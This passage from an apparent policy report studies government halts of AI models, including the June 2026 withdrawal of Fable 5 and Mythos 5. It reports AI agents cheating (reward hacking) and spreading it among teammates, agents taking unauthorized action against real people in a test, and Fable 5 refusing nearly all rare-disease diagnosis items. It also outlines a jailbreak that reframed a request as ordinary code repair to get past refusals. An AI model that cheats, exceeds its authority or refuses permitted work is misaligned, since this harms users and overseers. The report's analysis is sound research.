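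With other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This complicates planning a halt, because customers who lose a good model will usually look for another good one, which may make many of the same errors.

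In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labor market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, so the gap may not all be error. But if one firm's model turned down an applicant unfairly, the next firm's model might do the same.

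Later research supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The result held after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate how independent a group of models is, and that auditors should compare how the models behave.

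*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline (how much agreement one expects) and with the choice of models and questions. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong option as equally tempting, but many exam questions include one wrong answer that almost anybody might choose. When two careful students both got such a question wrong, they would also agree more than a third of the time.

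This objection matters less to an official planning a halt than to a researcher. If the replacement writes down the same wrong dose, the patient is no better off, even if the mistake was a natural one. The more important limit is that the 60 percent figure covers only questions both models got wrong. Suppose the replacement correctly answers half of the questions the halted model got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the rest, 30 percent of the original errors return unchanged and 20 percent are replaced by different errors. The replacement will also get some questions wrong that the halted model got right.

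Shared errors also make it harder to correct a model's past mistakes after a shutdown. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. A hospital that uses a replacement model to check the halted model's old notes could miss errors for the same reason.

None of these studies measured misconduct. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but they may cheat in different scenarios, and the average doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would repeat a particular thing Fable 5.2 did. To find out, investigators would have to give the likely replacements the task that went wrong, as Anthropic did with the reported bypass in June 2026 before its models came back.

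### How soon an equal appears

Even if only one model has a dangerous ability today, another may soon have it, and between closed models there can be no lag at all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind them. Halting any one of the four would have left a model of about equal general ability on sale at another company.

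An order to a rival company could still stop those models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. It takes the open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

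The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released on November 4, while other prominent releases since 2024 started between 71 and 175 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026.

For hacking, the skill that matters in the hospital case, the lag seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had estimated that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short, narrow tasks, but one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The same analysis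 put the gap for earlier open-weight models at six to ten months, so the lag may be shrinking, though the AISI and Epoch AI figures come from different tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

The lag between a model's release and an open-weight equivalent limits how long a halt can delay a skill's spread. Suppose a company releases a model with a new hacking skill on January 1 and the government halts it on March 1. If the lag is six to seven months, an open-weight model with the same skill arrives in July, so the halt delays the skill's spread by at most four to five months. If the lag is three months, the delay is at most one month.

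But the calculation applies only to abilities that only the newest closed models have. If the intruders need no more skill than the best models had a year ago, someone has already downloaded an open-weight model that can do the work. Raschka also notes that labs may reach these scores earlier with unreleased models, so a company can have an ability, and thieves or its own staff might misuse it, before any public comparison shows it.

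Open-weight models of similar capability may also behave worse. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models on Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, roughly four to eleven times as often as Fable 5.2. If a long halt pushed agent users towards those models, nobody, including the official, would be able to switch off the models they had moved to.

### What the laboratory leaves out

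The failure rate in a test can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. It published the report after agents in a July 2026 test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A commercial product keeps its filters on, which should lower the rate, but a business also gives its agent real accounts and real customers, so each failure can do more harm. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and cybersecurity agency (NCSC), introduces trials of AI in government cyber defense. It makes the general point that evaluation in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding.

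Agents in use also work together, which can change how they behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none.

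This could undermine a halt in a way the formula doesn't account for. A replacement agent often takes over the halted agent's files and logs. If those contain cheats that worked, a model that looked safe when Gray Swan tested it alone might start copying them, which would raise *k*. This is an inference, since Vaid's experiments did not involve a shutdown, but it gives businesses a reason to save a copy of the shared record for investigators and then remove the cheats from it before they connect the new model.

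Reports from users show that AI models also misbehave outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled only 6 percent of them as reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan's test measures, and 43 percent as overeagerness. It rated 3.4 percent of all the reports as severe. If the sample is at all representative, an official who compares models by their cheating rates misses most of what goes wrong.

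Researchers can't use the collection to rank the models, however. Nobody has verified the reports, and a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it behaves better. To calculate a rate for each model, researchers would need to know how many tasks people gave it, which the collection doesn't record.

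## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers for about two and a half weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended. Anthropic's other models and all those of its rivals remained available, so the episode gives some evidence of what a halt achieves when users can switch to other models.

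### From warning to withdrawal

Anthropic first released this type of model, which is unusually good at hacking, to very few customers. In April it gave Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could fix flaws in their software before hackers found them. About 40 more American companies followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to, and no other customer lost access.

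On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business, AWS, sold Fable 5 from the first day (AWS, 2026). Amazon's researchers tested the model and found a way round its safeguards that made it identify flaws in software. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this finding on June 11, but the Financial Times was told that Jassy had raised only broader concerns about leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

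Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter. The shutdown depended on Anthropic holding the weights and choosing to obey.

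### From foreign nationals to everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national in the United States who was not a permanent resident. It did not order the company to switch anything off. Export law regulates who receives a technology, and under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. On paper, then, the letter restricted two models for a particular group of users.

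Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the company couldn't offer the model, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The blogger thezvi quotes the exchange in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

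| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On sale to the public | Open to vetted partners | On |
| June 12, as ordered | Closed to foreign nationals | Closed to foreign nationals | On |
| June 12, in practice | Closed to everyone | Closed to everyone | On |
| June 26 | Closed to everyone | Cleared for more than 100 US institutions | On |
| July 1 | On sale worldwide, with a new filter | Open to a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion | On |

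Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public product. Mythos 5 was meant to have fewer safeguards because its users were vetted. thezvi argues that even a serious bypass of Fable 5 gave no reason to take Mythos 5 from companies that were using it for defense. The government may have had a separate reason. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the controls to a concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. thezvi cites reporting in The Verge that this concern came from confusion with the brief incident some weeks earlier.

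Mythos 5, the less restricted product, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick cleared it for a list of American institutions and their foreign employees but didn't mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government could check a list of a hundred names but not the whole public. The list left out foreign partners. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

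Defining the halt by nationality also shut out people who could have helped. Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included researchers it needed to repair the safeguards, lost access until June 26. thezvi notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test those safeguards before the launch, lost access too. Britain asked for an exemption, and the administration refused.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government could do this. Fable 5's customers receive its answers but not its weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*,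 found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that a control could apply to the weights, to dangerous answers or to any use of the model. A control on the weights alone would have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing them without affecting ordinary customers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

A week later the government lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and to the cloud companies that resell it soon after. Perez observes that existing rules for stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged reopening,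 so the two sides had to negotiate it.

### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main objection was that the order left the same capabilities available in other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives the results of Anthropic's investigation into Amazon's report, says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on that task produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so no American order could have withdrawn it.

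In these tests, a company was assessing its own case, but outside experts largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, wrote that Fable 5 had refused to check some code for security problems, then did much the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary repair. The flaws were either already public or planted for the test. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and named rival models that could do similar reviews.

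The government never published a specific finding. Its case has to be pieced together from remarks by officials and people close to them:

- David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.
- An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.
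- Media reports collected by Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also mention fears of unauthorized Chinese access.
- Officials complained that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously or honored a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

The last complaint is about the company's conduct and is irrelevant to whether its model was more dangerous than others. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which makes it harder to tell how much the technical evidence mattered.

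The same test result could leave both sides convinced because they were partly arguing about different harms. If the harm is what Fable 5 did in Amazon's test, a determined attacker can get the same result elsewhere, so in the earlier formula *k*/*h* is 1, *d* is close to 1, and the halt removes almost none of the harm. If the bypass could also have opened up the model's full hacking ability, which no other public model matched, the halt could remove much more. For example, using invented numbers, if 90 percent of attackers switched to models a fifth as dangerous, the halt would remove 82 percent of the harm.

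thezvi gives the best version of the government's argument, while rejecting it: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the important fact is that it got out. He also proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Researchers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then see whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 did any better than people using the other two. Anthropic's published comparison was easier to pass, because it used the flaws from Amazon's report, which weaker models could find. Anthropic does state that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and on the public evidence it is probably right.

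The argument about substitutes does not apply to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so its users, vetted companies repairing their own systems, had no equivalent to switch to. While Mythos 5 was off, the order left these defenders without it, but anyone who wanted to repeat what Amazon had done with Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8.

### Blocking one ability

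The government originally demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or remove the models. Anthropic eventually fixed it with a new classifier that screens both requests to Fable 5 and its answers. When the classifier detects the behavior described in Amazon's report, it stops Fable 5 from responding, notifies the user, and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 continues to handle the user's other work, so the classifier halts a capability in one product rather than the whole model.

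Anthropic's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a *safety margin* of requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's bypass fell within the margin and was not a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30.

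The new classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If up to 1 percent of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times could have up to a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in the report, and a different technique might work more often.

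A more basic problem is that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account can find the same flaws without any bypass. Someone whose request the classifier diverts may therefore get much the same help. For the behavior that caused the shutdown, the fix changes which model answers and possibly little else. The fix would be more useful if the technique could be extended to attacks that Opus 4.8 can't manage, which is again how the government describes the danger.

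Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this, writing that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic questions about biology.

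A July 2026 test shows how much Fable 5's biology filter can block. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes giving the model medical questions through its API. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none and ranked the right diagnosis first in roughly 21 to 28 percent of cases. The biology filter was part of the product from the start and is separate from the one Anthropic built in June, but the two work in a similar way.

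The fallback didn't work in that test either. Fable 5 refused 1,945 items across all the benchmarks, and there is no sign in the API's records that Opus 4.8 answered any of them. Aesop Academy (2026) offers a likely explanation: developers using the API have to request the fallback with a setting, whereas users of Anthropic's app get it automatically. A hospital whose software lacked that setting would get an empty reply. Anyone who orders a capability halt with a fallback would need to check that the fallback is turned on in customers' software.

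Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would rate a bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion tests for substitution, so a bypass would score low if a weaker public model could already do the same thing. Amazon's bypass would have scored very low on that criterion.

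That is sensible for deciding whether to halt one model. But once several companies sell models with the same dangerous skill, a bypass of any one of them adds little to what attackers can already do. Every bypass then scores low, even though the total danger is greater than when only one model had the skill. An official would need some other measure to decide when to act against all of them.

### Where the traffic went

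The best available data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. A commentator's article, *Quantitative Analysis*, uses daily figures from OpenRouter's interface to calculate each company's share of the tokens (short pieces of words) that users sent. The ban began on the Friday night of the second week.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
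|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The article concludes that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained most of the usage that Anthropic lost, but the figures support this much less well than they seem to. If the conclusion is right, an American order meant to protect national security moved users to Chinese models that nobody can withdraw.

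GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, four days after the ban (the article wrongly says one day). From Saturday to Monday, when Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 was not yet available, Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion. If Fable 5's users had been rushing to GLM, some of them should have started using GLM-5.1 by Monday. GLM use jumped only on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model.

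GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users in June even without a ban. Tunguz, an investor, noted on June 2, before Fable 5 was released, that token use on OpenRouter surges after a new model launches and that open-weight models already had 69.1 percent of the volume he could classify. GLM-5.2 also ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three long coding tests, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and it cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5.

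Anthropic also lost too little traffic to account for most of GLM-5.2's. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth, a loss of 0.32 trillion. By the fourth week GLM-5.2 was handling about 2.1 trillion, more than six times that amount. The rest must have come from growth in the market or from other companies. MiniMax's share fell by 4.3 percentage points over the same period, more than Anthropic's 3.1, though no government had switched off any of MiniMax's models.

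Anthropic's fall also looks larger because it is measured from the week Fable 5 launched. In the week before the launch, Anthropic handled roughly 4.6 trillion tokens, or 19.1 percent of a total of about 24 trillion. In the last full week of the ban, it handled over a fifth more than that, though the market as a whole had grown faster.

The zero for GLM in the first two weeks is an error or the result of an odd way of counting. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 alone would have had nearly 2 percent of the first week's traffic, so the weekly figures seem to include only GLM-5.2. The result for the later weeks looks sound because an independent estimate agrees with it. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), by the research firm Sacra, puts GLM-5.2 at about 570 billion tokens a day out of some 250 trillion a month, or roughly 7 percent. Sacra counts far more traffic overall, and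 attributes the shift towards Chinese models to developers looking for cheaper ways to do easy tasks.

Company totals also don't show the most likely substitution, from Fable 5 back to Opus 4.8, because those users stayed with Anthropic. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Opus 4.8 was the next-best model on a widely used index, four points behind Fable 5, and developers already using Claude would have had little to change. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have built much around it. Halting a model that companies had relied on for a year might produce a very different pattern.

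OpenRouter's customers are also a special group, because they chose a service made for switching between models. The data leaves out people who use Claude through Anthropic's app or buy directly from the company. It can't show whether anyone with bad intentions moved, or where. It also gives no diversion ratio for Fable 5, because calculating one would require knowing how much users had sent to the model and what each of them did next.

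Some companies may have switched later. Alex Stamos, who organised the security professionals' letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American providers and preparing to run open-weight models on other hardware. A company with these preparations might have sent no extra traffic to a rival in June, but it could move within minutes if the government ordered another halt.

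### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

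The government had no order to enforce here. Perez attributes its leverage to voluntary testing agreements, and OpenAI complied while objecting to the process. The administration and OpenAI reportedly both regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos in hacking. An official had told Axios in June that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. In effect, the government was starting to treat these models as a class, with Mythos as the threshold, although it had published no test for which models qualified.

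The restriction was also broader than that threshold implies. GPT-5.6 was a family of three models, and OpenAI held back all of them. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as matching GPT-5.5's performance at half the cost. GPT-5.5 was already on sale to everyone, so delaying Terra denied customers a lower price but, if OpenAI's description was accurate, kept very little new ability from attackers.

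Unlike the withdrawal of Fable 5, the delay did not take away a model that customers were already using. DW reported that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The models went on general sale on July 9. Fable 5 had been back for eight days by then, so OpenAI's customers could try that competing model while they waited.

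## Other observed shutdowns: cutting off a provider or a capability

When the June order withdrew two of Anthropic's models from every customer, another part of the US government was already removing all of the company's models from a single customer, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War).

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth declared the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label in American law for suppliers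 whose products could be used to sabotage or disable government systems.

The department argued in part that Anthropic might halt Claude itself. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could alter the model's weights and safeguards. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Even a customer guaranteed access to one version still depends on the provider for the next.

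Hegseth at first barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the department soon limited the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defense contracts. President Trump also ordered other federal agencies to drop the company, but a judge in San Francisco blocked that ban in late March. By April, according to MeriTalk, other agencies could keep using Claude, and so could defense contractors on non-Pentagon work.

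This halt therefore applied to a whole provider, but only for one buyer, and the public kept its access. It covered every Claude model, including any that Anthropic might release later, so the company couldn't satisfy the department by replacing one version with another.

### Seven months to remove one provider

The department phased Claude out rather than switching it off on the day of the announcement. In a memo of March 6, it gave units and contractors up to 180 days to remove Claude from military systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that units could keep using Claude for critical work after that where "no viable alternative exists", provided they submitted a plan for managing the risk.

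Hegseth's original six-month deadline would have fallen on August 27, and the March memo's 180-day deadline on September 2. A nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on July 9, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1.

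Reporting every use was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. Breaking Defense points out that a contractor may not be able to tell which of its applications rely on Claude. An official who shuts down a provider in an emergency would face the same problem, because nobody would have a full list of what would stop working.

The military also kept using Claude while it looked for replacements. In early March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports that the military had used Claude in operations against Iran after the phase-out began. Two weeks later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to move those operations to other products would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

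Rivals were ready to replace Claude before the military had finished switching its systems. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said that ten companies in his firm's portfolio had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. But on September 10, more than six months after the announcement, Michael said that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, a military platform supplied by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier.

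Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men have reasons to say so, since Michael was a party to the dispute and Palantir sells the platform. Neither offered figures comparing the work before and after the change.

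In the earlier formula, *d* was close to 1 because the department intended other models to take over all of the work. It also kept Claude running until the new models were in place, which avoided a gap in service but let whatever danger Claude posed continue for months. The official in the hospital case couldn't accept that tradeoff while the break-ins continued.

The replacements probably did not remove the danger. If the danger was that a supplier might refuse to let its model do certain things, another supplier could refuse too. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added the limits on surveillance that Anthropic had wanted, after pressure from its staff and the public. Using several suppliers would be a better remedy, because the refusal of any one would matter less. Michael himself said that the Pentagon's reliance on only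 one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco set aside the designation under the narrower law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

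On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority held that this broader law doesn't require the government to show that a supplier has bad motives.

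The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic rather than exclude only the uses that worried the department, because this avoided the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. A government buying AI under this law can thus exclude a whole provider without first showing that a narrower exclusion would fail. The power covers only what the government and its contractors use, so nobody could have used it to cut off the hospital intruders.

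Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a company that openly enforces its contract terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a legal analysis from November 20, Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the label remains in effect. If Anthropic wins, a judge could require the department and its contractors to undo much of the removal, according to Breaking Defense.

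### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Better numbers are available for an earlier halt, though it affected a much weaker generation of AI. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, kept working in Italy, so the block cut off one product, not the provider.

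Programmers store and share code on GitHub, which records the time of every public action. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used these records to follow more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. It measured how Italians' activity changed after the block, then subtracted the change over the same days in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. This removes anything that affected all three countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

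The main measure was the *release*, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent published a release on an average day. In the first two business days of the block, that figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. Over the next three business days, the difference was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

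According to the paper's summary, Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent, but the results support only a weaker claim. Software releases are rare, and three broader measures of activity showed no clear change. Among users who listed no organisation, no measure showed a clear change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians quickly looked for ways round the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country, rose compared with a weighted mix of other EU countries. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the dip in releases probably came from time spent trying to get round the block. Anyone who succeeded was still sending personal data to OpenAI, so the block did not protect them from the harm that concerned the regulator.

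A year later they replaced the paper with a larger one that reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to record some productive activity in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced users showed no overall change, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners took longer to notice.

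*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same block, estimates an immediate productivity loss of 8.7 percent in one of its samples. It notes that this figure understates the loss among people who were cut off, because the calculation also counts people who got round the block as cut off. If a third of the Italian users had kept their access and lost nothing, the loss among the rest would have been about 13 percent.

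These results disagree on whether losing ChatGPT hurt programmers at all, so they are a poor basis for predicting the harm from a halt now, when many businesses run agents all day. They also don't show what people used instead, so a quick return to normal could mean that users had switched to something else or that they had never depended much on ChatGPT. The 2024 paper lists Claude and Google's Bard as available alternatives, although Google had then opened Bard only to users in the United States and Britain. The increase in VPN searches and Tor use is more useful to an official, because it suggests that some people will look for a way back to the same model if it is still running abroad.

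### When providers fail by accident

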